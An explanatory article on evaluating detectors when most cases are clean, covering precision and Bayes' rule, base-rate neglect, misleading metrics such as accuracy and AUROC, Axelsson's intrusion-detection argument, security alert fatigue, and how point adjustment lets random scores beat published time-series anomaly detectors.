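# How to score detectors when most cases have nothing wrong with them

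## How detectors are scored and why clean cases matter

A detector is a procedure that examines an item and either raises an alarm or does not. The item can be a network connection, a mammogram, a list of references or a record of an AI agent's actions. An alarm indicates that the item contains the kind of flaw the detector is set up to find, such as an intrusion, a tumour, an invented source or an act of sabotage. Most such flaws are rare, so nearly all the items a detector examines are *clean cases*, which have nothing wrong with them and for which the correct output is no alarm.

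To score a detector, evaluators run it on items whose true state they know and count its mistakes. They have reason to include many *flawed cases*, items that contain the flaw, because each one tests whether the detector can find it. But most items in actual use are clean, and a detector that looks excellent on a test where half the items are flawed can still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

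### The four outcomes

Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are flawed, and a detector flags 90% of the flawed items and 5% of the clean ones. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is flawed and whether the detector flags it.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 90 true alarms | 10 misses | 100 |
| Clean | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct silences | 9,900 |
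| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all items that are flawed: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The *hit rate* is the share of flawed cases that raise an alarm: 90 of 100. Machine-learning researchers call it recall and doctors call it sensitivity. The *miss rate* is the remaining 10%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean cases that raise an alarm: 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 95% here.
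- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are true: 90 of 585, or about 15%.

Readers can easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. Here, dividing the 495 false alarms by the number of clean cases gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, while dividing them by the total number of alarms shows that 85% of alarms are false. Many evaluations give only the hit rate (or miss rate) and the false-alarm rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that watch for misbehaviour by other models, defines its two main measures this way. Both rates are useful, but a reviewer cannot work out from them alone how likely an alarm is to be real.

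A detector usually gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more flawed cases but also sets off more false alarms. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) tries five thresholds on one set of scores for 2,000 simulated cases, a tenth of them flawed. The highest threshold gave a hit rate of 78% and a precision of 70%, while the lowest gave a hit rate of 95% and a precision of 35%. The choice of threshold often depends on the *alarm budget*, the number of alarms that reviewers can examine in a given time or per thousand items.

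### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. A randomly chosen item is flawed and raises an alarm with probability $\pi h$. It is clean and raises an alarm with probability $(1-\pi)f$. Those are the only two ways to get an alarm, so the probability that an item is flawed, given that it raised one, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

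This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With the example's numbers, it gives $0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495)$, or 15%. On a test set in which half the items are flawed, the same detector with the same two rates produces 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, so its precision is 95%.

The rule is easier to work out in one's head with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that an item is flawed are 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by $h/f$, which is 18, so they become 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. An alarm from this detector is strong evidence, in that it makes a flaw about fifteen times as probable, but a flaw is still unlikely because so few items have one.

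When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than the hit rate does. If the example detector caught every flaw, its precision would rise from 15% to 17%. Halving its false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 27%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, roughly the prevalence times the hit rate. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, it would have to fall to about 0.09%. Measuring a rate that small takes thousands of clean cases, more than many test sets contain.

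### Base-rate neglect

If 1% of cases have something wrong with them, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean cases, only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Most people given these figures do not guess a number that low. Psychologists call this error *base-rate neglect*, which here means judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how common problems are.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported the classic experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer (or, for half the participants, a lawyer). Participants could earn a bonus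 for coming close to the estimates of an expert panel.

One group was told that 30% of the people described were engineers, and the other that 70% were. By Bayes' rule, this difference should have multiplied the odds of "engineer" by 5.44 for every description, but the average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. One description, of a man named Dick, was deliberately uninformative. It described him as married, able, motivated and liked by his colleagues. The correct answers for Dick were therefore 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. When the same people were asked about a man with no description, they answered 30% and 70%. They knew how to use a base rate, but stopped using it when they were given a description, even a useless one.

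The cab problem is closer to the situation of someone reading an alarm. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Green. Tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The witness acts as a detector of Green cabs with a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a prevalence of 15%. The formula gives a precision of 41%, which is the probability that the cab was Green given the witness's report. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, found that subjects' median answer was 80%. More than a third gave exactly that answer, and only about a tenth came close to 41%.

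This does not seem to be a failure of arithmetic. Bar-Hillel cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic in which people chose among written arguments about which facts in the problem mattered. Half of them chose the argument that only the witness's reliability was relevant, though the correct argument was on the list. In the journal version, Bar-Hillel (1980) proposed that people rank information by how specifically it seems to bear on the case and let the more specific item dominate. A base rate describes a whole population, so it looks like background. When Bar-Hillel rewrote the problems so that both facts seemed equally relevant, people combined them.

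Textbooks overstate how certain it is that people generally neglect base rates. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) returned to the problem of the engineers and lawyers to ask whether the result depended on how people pictured the problem, especially whether they took the random drawing of descriptions seriously. In the 1990s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and separately Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, showed that people's reasoning comes much closer to Bayes' rule when a problem uses counts instead of percentages. A count such as "of 585 alarms, 90 are true" is hard to misread, but evaluations of detectors seldom present their results this way.

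### Accuracy and the detector that never raises an alarm

The most familiar score is *accuracy*, the share of all cases on which the detector is right. In the example, the detector is right on 90 flawed and 9,405 clean cases, so its accuracy is just under 95%. A detector that never raises an alarm is right on all 9,900 clean cases and wrong on the 100 flawed ones, which gives it an accuracy of 99%.

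The silent detector has higher accuracy than the real one exactly when false alarms outnumber true ones, that is, when precision is below one half. Switching to the real detector gains $\pi h$ in accuracy through true alarms and loses $(1-\pi)f$ through false ones. Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, but they rarely do equal harm. If they did, the silent detector would be the better choice here. In the example, the real detector raises 5.5 false alarms for each flaw it finds, so it is worth running if a miss does more than 5.5 times the harm of a false alarm.

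Meteorologists debated this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made 2,803 forecasts in the spring of 1884 of whether a district would have a tornado in the coming hours. Tornadoes struck on 51 of those occasions. Finley had forecast 28 of them and raised 72 false alarms, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

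Finley's forecasts nevertheless had some value. His hit rate was 55% and his false-alarm rate was under 3%, a combination nobody could reach by guessing. Later that year, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed scoring the forecasts by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives Finley 0.52 and gives zero to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

Peirce's score is closely related to *balanced accuracy*, the average of the hit rate and the specificity. Balanced accuracy gives the silent detector 50% and the example detector 92.5%, so it ranks them correctly. But the example detector's score stays at 92.5% whether one item in two is flawed or one in a million. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a contest to find early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a system's usefulness, because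 even a low false-alarm rate can produce too many false alarms for clinical use.

### F1, AUROC and average precision

Researchers who know that accuracy misleads usually report one of three other summaries. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, an average that stays near the smaller of the two. In terms of counts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true alarms}}{2 \times \text{true alarms} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

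The example detector has an F1 of 0.92 on the test where half the cases are flawed and 0.26 when only 1% are. A detector that never raises an alarm scores zero on both, but the F1 formula has no term for clean cases correctly left alone. Baygin and colleagues held the counts at 90 true alarms, 10 misses and 10 false alarms while raising the number of clean cases correctly left alone from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900, even though the share of clean cases that set off an alarm fell from all of them to one in a thousand.

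*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random flawed case scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has 0.5. If the example detector gives only two scores, "alarm" and "no alarm", the flawed case scores higher with probability 0.9 × 0.95 and ties with probability 0.14, so the AUROC is 0.925. Prevalence does not affect AUROC, because every comparison is between one flawed case and one clean case.

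*Average precision* also covers all thresholds. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision at each step, weighted by how much the hit rate rose. The result is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, which many papers report as AUPRC. A random ranking scores about the prevalence, so a score of 0.14 is far above chance when 1% of items are flawed but below chance when half are.

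For the example detector, with its hit rate and false-alarm rate unchanged, the measures come out as follows.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Average precision | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 67% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.925 | 94.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.925 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.925 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

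As the share of clean cases grows, precision, F1 and average precision fall sharply, AUROC stays the same, and accuracy rises slightly. The same happens with finer-grained scores. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 flawed and 100 clean cases, then duplicated the clean scores until there were 9,900. AUROC was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. In a simulation from *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring image analysis, AUROC was 0.95 but average precision was 0.32.

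Average precision is not necessarily the better measure. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, favour precision-based plots for rare flaws, but McDermott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that rarity alone settles the matter. Readers need to know the prevalence of flaws in the test set to interpret an F1 or an average precision, and they cannot compare two such figures from test sets with different mixes of flawed and clean cases.

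The threshold that scores best also depends on how common flaws are. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the threshold that maximised F1 for one simulated model rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99 as the rate of flaws fell from one in a hundred to one in a million. A team that tunes its threshold on a test with many flaws will set it too low for cases where flaws are rare.

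AUROC, average precision and F1 can't score a perfect detector on a test set with no flawed cases. AUROC and average precision are undefined because both need at least one flawed case. F1 is zero if the detector raises any false alarms and undefined (zero divided by zero) if it raises none. The false-alarm rate can still be used on such a test set.

### The assumption of fixed rates

Every figure in the table is valid only if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same when prevalence changes. If they do, anyone can use the two rates from a test where half the cases are flawed to compute the precision to expect when 1% are flawed. Baygin and colleagues set the same condition for their own curves, which do not describe a detector whose behaviour changes with the mix of cases.

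The assumption is reasonable for a fixed program that judges each item separately, as long as the flawed and clean cases in the test resemble those in use. It can fail if the detector behaves differently when flawed cases are rare, as people do when they search for something that hardly ever turns up. It can also fail because "clean" covers very different items. Some clean cases, called *hard negatives*, look like flawed ones. Examples include a legitimate but unusual login and a real reference with a misprinted year.

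Suppose that the example detector raises an alarm on 32% of hard negatives and on 2% of other clean cases. If 10% of the clean cases are hard negatives, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. A test with no hard negatives would give a false-alarm rate of 2% and, at a prevalence of 1%, a predicted precision of 31%. In a workplace where 30% of the clean cases are hard negatives, the false-alarm rate would be 11%, and precision at the same prevalence would be under 8%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that the precision of detectors of hijacked AI agents depended as much on the mix of clean cases as on how rare the attacks were.

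## Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system reads records of computer and network activity, nearly all of it harmless, and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. *Signature detection* compares the activity with descriptions of known attacks. *Anomaly detection* learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has described before.

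### Axelsson's calculation

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of intrusion detection systems far more than the hit rate does. He published a longer version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

Axelsson's argument starts from an imaginary small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With detailed logging switched on, it might produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, and used two in the calculation. An earlier study of attack traces in system logs suggested that an average intrusion affects about ten records. Two intrusions would therefore account for 20 of the 1,000,000 records, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000.

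Axelsson next assumed that a single security officer, who probably has other duties too, answers the site's alarms. He found no experiments on how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He settled on a limit of one false alarm for every true one. Even that was generous, since the studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in the device at a much lower rate of false alarms.

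Under these two assumptions, the required false-alarm rate is roughly the prevalence times the hit rate. For a detector that catches 70% of intrusions, the required rate is 1.4 in 100,000. Axelsson gave a round figure of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, precision is 58% for this detector and 67% for one that catches every intrusion.

The table below applies the formula to a wider range of rates. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, and the false alarms are counted in those events.

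| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision, hit rate 100% | Precision, hit rate 70% | Precision, hit rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 67% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day here, and at most two true ones. One officer might just have time to check all 102, but Axelsson doubted that this would help, because an officer who repeatedly finds nothing learns to ignore the alarms. He cited burglars' old advice to tamper with an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off by mistake.

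Because attacks are so rare, the absence of an alarm also seems more informative than it is. When no alarm sounds, the chance that an event is harmless is above 99.99%, whatever the detector's hit rate. This is true even of a detector that never raises an alarm.

Axelsson's inputs were guesses, which he called subjective, and the tolerable false-alarm rate depends on them. A site with twenty intrusions a day instead of two could tolerate a rate ten times higher, about 1 in 10,000. He expected the tolerable rate to fall, because faster computers would produce more records and attacks would probably not multiply as quickly.

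### How existing detectors compared

Axelsson then compared the requirement with three sets of published results. Where a source gave a range, he took the most flattering value.

The oldest results, from 1993, covered two anomaly detectors, both with false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The second set came from a 1999 study in which Warrender and colleagues trained several methods on sequences of requests that nine programs made to the operating system, mostly on machines in real use. Two of the methods came close to the requirement.

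Lincoln Laboratory ran the third and largest test for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The testers simulated a network, modelled its ordinary traffic on traffic at an Air Force base and a research institute, and inserted attacks. All the detectors Axelsson discussed from this test used signatures. The best came close to the requirement, and two others he plotted missed it by a factor of ten or more. Across all the detectors that fell short, the false-alarm rates were ten to a thousand times too high, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real.

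Even the good DARPA result may overstate the detectors' performance. On attacks that were new to the detectors, hit rates fell sharply but false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not rise because the testers had changed the attacks but left the background traffic much as it was in the training data. If so, detectors with a narrow model of normal traffic were never tested on unfamiliar harmless traffic, which they might have flagged. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

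He therefore concluded only that anomaly detectors seemed far from the goal and that signature detectors were an open question. He added that proving the goal unreachable would take as much work as reaching it.

### What the rate counts

The denominator of a false-alarm rate depends on what the evaluator counts as one case. Suppose that Axelsson's site handles 2,000 network sessions a day, and that on one day a detector catches both intrusions but also raises ten false alarms, each set off by a single record in a different session.

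| Unit counted | Units in a day | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit record | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Event of ten records | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Network session | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Day (if it had no intrusion) | 1 | 100% |

Every row describes the same day, in which the officer gets twelve alarms and two are real. A developer who wants a low false alarm rate can get one by counting packets, the small chunks of data that networks carry. A rate of 1 in 100,000 gave Axelsson's officer one false alarm, but on a link that carries 100 million packets a day, it would produce 1,000 a day.

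Published rates are hard to compare because studies count events differently. The DARPA test assumed 66,000 events a day and Axelsson assumed 100,000, so he had to rescale the DARPA results. He could not say exactly how many records a DARPA event contained, and he listed the choice of unit among the problems he had not solved.

Precision can also shift without any change to the detector, if evaluators group true alarms differently from false ones. For example, a detector might judge each record separately, catch every intrusion record and have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. It would flag the 20 intrusion records and ten harmless ones, for a precision of 67%. If the officer's software merges alarms from the same attack, the 20 true alarms become two. The ten false alarms are scattered and do not merge, so precision falls to 17%.

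Measuring alarms per day avoids most of these problems. A manager can compare the figure directly with the staff hours available, and evaluators can compare two detectors on the same network without agreeing on what counts as an event. The figure depends on the size of the network, so it means little without a description of the site. It should also be reported with the number of intrusions caught, because a detector that never raises an alarm has the best possible figure.

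### Alarm volumes in 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of daily alarm volume vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of the use of language models in security teams, notes that no standard benchmark exists. It cites one source in which the median organisation receives about 100 alarms a day and the largest close to 1,000, and others that give figures well above 10,000.

Much of the spread seems to come from people counting at different stages of the process. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating attacks, includes figures from December 2025 for one security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems. The centre received thousands of raw alarms a day, and hundreds still needed a person after automatic filtering. Analysts took 10 to 20 minutes over each high-severity alarm. At that pace, 300 alarms a day would take 50 to 100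 hours of daily work.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams narrow their detection rules, relays figures from another centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day. Only 0.01% of the alarms were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, which is not far from what Axelsson had imagined for a much smaller site. Another 27% came from attempted attacks that had not led to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

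The precision of that centre's detectors is either 0.01% or about 27%, depending on whether they should find failed attempts. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, which now looks far too low for a large organisation, though it still looks reasonable if only successful intrusions count. The 49% are hard negatives because the rule worked as written but nothing was wrong.

No team can read 24,000 alarms a day, and many will go unexamined. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes measuring this as the *uninvestigated rate*, the share of alarms on which nobody reaches a decision. According to the survey, Axelsson's base-rate problem is still a primary driver of alert fatigue, in which analysts see so many false alarms that they start to miss real attacks.

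### Evaluation outside the laboratory

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators of real networks made so little use of anomaly detection after many years of research on it. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, starts by observing that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has seen before, whereas anomaly detection requires it to recognise things it has not seen. The paper adds that mistakes have unusually serious consequences in this field. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

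They also pointed out that normal traffic varies enormously, even over short periods. A detector trained on one week's traffic in one laboratory has therefore seen only a small part of what normal traffic can look like. They called another problem the *semantic gap*: an anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. Many unusual things on a network are harmless, so a perfect detector of unusual traffic could still be a poor detector of attacks.

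A decade later, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked how often such mistakes occur. They looked for ten common pitfalls in 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Base-rate neglect, which they call the base-rate fallacy, was fully present in 10% of the papers. A third used unsuitable performance measures, and 47% tested their systems only in the laboratory.

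The count of three papers in 30 is probably low, because the reviewers recorded a pitfall only when the text or code made it clear, and otherwise gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also filed papers that reported the wrong measures under a separate heading. Forty-nine of the reviewed papers' authors answered a survey. Of these, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers, and only 46% thought it easy to avoid.

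Arp and colleagues also repeated an experiment on network traffic. The data cover 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network of three PCs and nine household devices, during which the Mirai malware began to spread. Kitsune, a well-known detector built from thirteen small neural networks, computes 115 features for every packet. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count falls outside the usual range.

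| | AUROC | Hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The two AUROCs look similar, but at the low false-alarm rate Kitsune misses about 12% of malicious packets, while the simple rule misses 0.4%. Arp and colleagues therefore suggest computing the area under the curve only up to the highest false-alarm rate users would tolerate.

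The packet-counting rule did so well because of a fault in the data, so its score is not a reason to defend a network that way. All harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began, 74 minutes in, so the detectors never had to pick out the attack from ordinary traffic. On a working network, the attack would be a tiny part of the total. A test like this contains plenty of harmless traffic, but none during the attack, when the two would be hardest to tell apart.

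### Combining weak alarms

One reply to Axelsson is that detectors can be combined, so no single alarm has to be convincing. At his prevalence, a detector with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a precision of 1.4%. Suppose a second detector has the same rates, and analysts act only when both flag the same event. If the detectors' errors are independent, the pair has a hit rate of 49%, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and a precision of 91%.

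The benefit of requiring two detectors to agree depends on their false alarms being independent. Detectors that watch the same network tend to raise false alarms on the same unusual but harmless events. If the second detector flags one in ten of the events on which the first raised a false alarm, the pair's false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 and its precision is only 9%.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a practical version of the idea on eight sets of alarms. Their program gives each alarm a risk score, which rises if the rule behind the alarm has a high severity level, if many alarms or many different kinds of alarm involve the same machine at about the same time, or if the alarm is of a rare or irregular kind. They tested the program on each set in turn, using weights tuned on the other seven. The average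 AUROC was 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking alarms by severity alone.

It is more useful for a security team to know what happens when analysts can read only the top tenth of the list. In the set with the lowest share of true alarms, 44 out of 9,186, the program put 43 of them in the top tenth. Ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. But the top tenth still contained about 919 alarms, so precision rose only from 0.5% to just under 5%. The recording lasted a little under four days, which works out to nearly 240 alarms a day, or at least 40 hours of work at the pace reported in *SherAgent*. The results were much better in a second set, where the top tenth held 50 of 51 true alarms, precision rose from 3% to 27%, and analysts would have had about seven alarms a day to read.

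Both sets are easier than Axelsson's site. Uetz and colleagues had another set in which attacks caused only two of 130,000 alarms, or 1.5 in 100,000. They left it out because two true alarms would have made the scores unstable. This was reasonable, since the hit rate could only have been 0%, 50% or 100%. But the set was the closest to Axelsson's prevalence, and it would have been useful to report how many false alarms ranked above the two true ones. At the other extreme, they kept a set in which 98% of the alarms were true.

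The one recording from a real company also shows how much the counting unit matters. One tool watching 44 servers raised 15,060 alarms in under six days, of which 1,866 (12%) were true. All the true alarms came from a single attack that the researchers had staged. Counting by incident gives one attack and more than 13,000 false alarms.

### Waiting before acting

The combined scores can also be delayed. The program of Uetz and colleagues scores each alarm using the alarms before and after it, so a score can arrive half an hour late. When they restricted the program to earlier alarms, its average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity.

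Some researchers have tried to optimise how long to wait after an alarm before acting against a user. Acting on every alarm is wasteful when few users are intruders, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes the user as the unit and derives the best waiting time mathematically. It finds this policy hard to apply in many situations and proposes a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than commonly used rules, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

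An m-strike rule is the easiest to test by hand. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are intruders, and that an intruder sets off an alarm on 70% of days and an honest user on 2%. On the first day there are 7 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so precision is about 3%. Requiring alarms on two days in a row leaves the team with about 5 intruders and 4 honest users to act against. Requiring three days in a row leaves 3 or 4 intruders and almost certainly no honest users.

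This has two problems. The first is that it again assumes a user's alarms are independent from day to day. Waiting removes false alarms that happen by chance, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a user's job. Some honest users probably have jobs that trigger the rule every day, since 49% of alarms had a business explanation. Suppose there are 50 such users. After three days they are all still on the list with the 3 or 4 intruders, and precision is about 6%.

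The second is that a rule that waits until the next day would catch mainly slow attacks. In the cases that *SherAgent* examined, most attacks were over within four hours, though a few lasted days or a month. An attacker who knows the rule can also space out the steps so that they never fall close enough together to count.

### Studying the false alarms

False alarms with persistent causes need a different remedy. Sommer and Paxson recommended examining false alarms as closely as true ones and finding out why each kind occurs. They also wanted researchers to find out why a detector succeeds, since it can be right for a bad reason, as the packet counter was.

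This can bring quick gains, because false alarms are rarely spread evenly. In the company recording of Uetz and colleagues, just six rules produced all 15,060 alarms. At Axelsson's site, a detector with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises 100 false alarms a day. If one misjudged backup program causes 90 of them, adding an exception for it raises precision from 1.4% to 12%. Reaching Axelsson's target would require removing 99 of the 100, and the remaining causes are likely to be more varied and harder to fix.

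An attacker whose activity matches an exception sets off no alarm, and a count of false alarms does not show the miss. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that the exceptions teams write to suppress false alarms build up in their rule collections and stay there. If the exception for the backup program also lowered the hit rate from 70% to 50%, precision would still rise from 1.4% to 9% and the officer would have far fewer alarms to check, but the site would miss two more intrusions every five days.

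## Time-series anomalies and a scoring rule that rewards random alarms

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the pressure in a pump recorded every second. Detectors score and flag individual points. Most recent detectors learn from a recording of normal operation, then score each new point by how badly they predict or reconstruct it.

As with network traffic, the results depend on what the evaluator counts as one case. Anomalies often last for many points. A stuck valve might upset a plant for ten minutes, which is 600 points at one point per second. If every point is a case, a detector that flags 30 of them has a hit rate of 5%, even though an engineer would have checked the valve after the first alarm.

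### Point adjustment

In 2018 researchers introduced *point adjustment* to deal with this. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator treats the whole stretch as flagged. Points outside the anomalies are unchanged, and the evaluator computes precision, hit rate and F1 as usual. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that the rule was based on the idea that a single alert during an anomaly is enough for someone to start repairing the system. The rule became a standard step, and some later papers reported only adjusted scores.

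One alarm is reasonably enough to count an anomaly as found, but the rule gives that alarm too much credit. Sehili and Zhang (2023), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, point out that the rule judges success by the event but counts true positives by the point. One lucky alarm in an anomaly of 500 points adds 500 true positives, while an alarm at a clean point adds only one false positive.

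Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, give an example in which a detector reports two short events, one inside a long anomaly and one outside it. Its F1 is 0.17 without adjustment and 0.95 with it. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves that early and late flags in an anomaly can earn the same adjusted hit rate, though a late alarm may be useless to the engineer.

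### Why random alarms score well

Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each point at random with probability $p$. The chance that it misses every point in an anomalous stretch of length $L$ is $(1-p)^L$, so it gets credit for the whole stretch with probability

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

When $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one random alarm is 1% for a single point, 63% for a stretch of 100 points and over 99% for a stretch of 500.

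In a series of 100,000 points with ten anomalous stretches of 500 points each, the random detector flags about 50 anomalous points and about 950 clean ones.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous points counted as found | 50 | 4,967 |
| Anomalous points counted as missed | 4,950 | 33 |
| False alarms | 950 | 950 |
| Precision | 5% | 84% |
| Hit rate | 1% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

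The detector raises the same 1,000 alarms in both columns, and 95% of them are false. Someone who read "precision 84%" would expect most alarms to be real.

The advantage depends on anomalies being long. If the same 5,000 anomalous points came in 500 stretches of ten, the adjusted F1 would be only 0.15. It also depends on anomalies being common. If the series had only one 500-point stretch instead of ten, a random detector's expected F1 would be about 0.6 at best. Evaluators often report F1 at whichever threshold scores highest on the test data, which for a random score means choosing the $p$ that gives the highest F1. In the example above, that $p$ is about 0.7% and gives an F1 of 0.92.

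### Random scores against published detectors

Kim and colleagues tried this on five widely used datasets. SWaT and WADI come from small-scale water plants, SMD from 28 servers, and MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft. They gave every point a random score between 0 and 1, averaged the results over five runs, and compared them with those of seven published deep-learning detectors (USAD, DAGMM, LSTM-VAE, OmniAnomaly, MSCRED, THOC and GDN). They also tested an untrained neural network.

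| Dataset | Anomalous points | Adjusted F1, random | Adjusted F1, best of seven | Plain F1, random | Plain F1, best of seven | Plain F1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.3% | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| WADI | 5.8% | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.236 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
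| SMD | 4.2% | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.466 |

With adjustment, random numbers beat all seven detectors on four datasets and four of the seven on SMD. The formula predicts the weaker result on SMD because anomalies there average 90 points in length, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets.

Without adjustment, the random score does almost exactly as well as flagging every point, which scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ at prevalence $\pi$. For MSL that is 0.190, and the seven published detectors scored between 0.190 and 0.217. With adjustment, they scored between 0.68 and 0.93 on the same data. The adjustment therefore made detectors that were hardly better than a continuous alarm look good.

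The untrained network did well for a different reason. Its small random weights keep its output close to zero whatever the input, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the input, and the score rises whenever a sensor reading jumps. Kim and colleagues also used the size of the raw input as a score, without a network. Only nine of the 35 pairings of a published detector with a dataset had a plain F1 above both of these baselines, and four of those nine used GDN.

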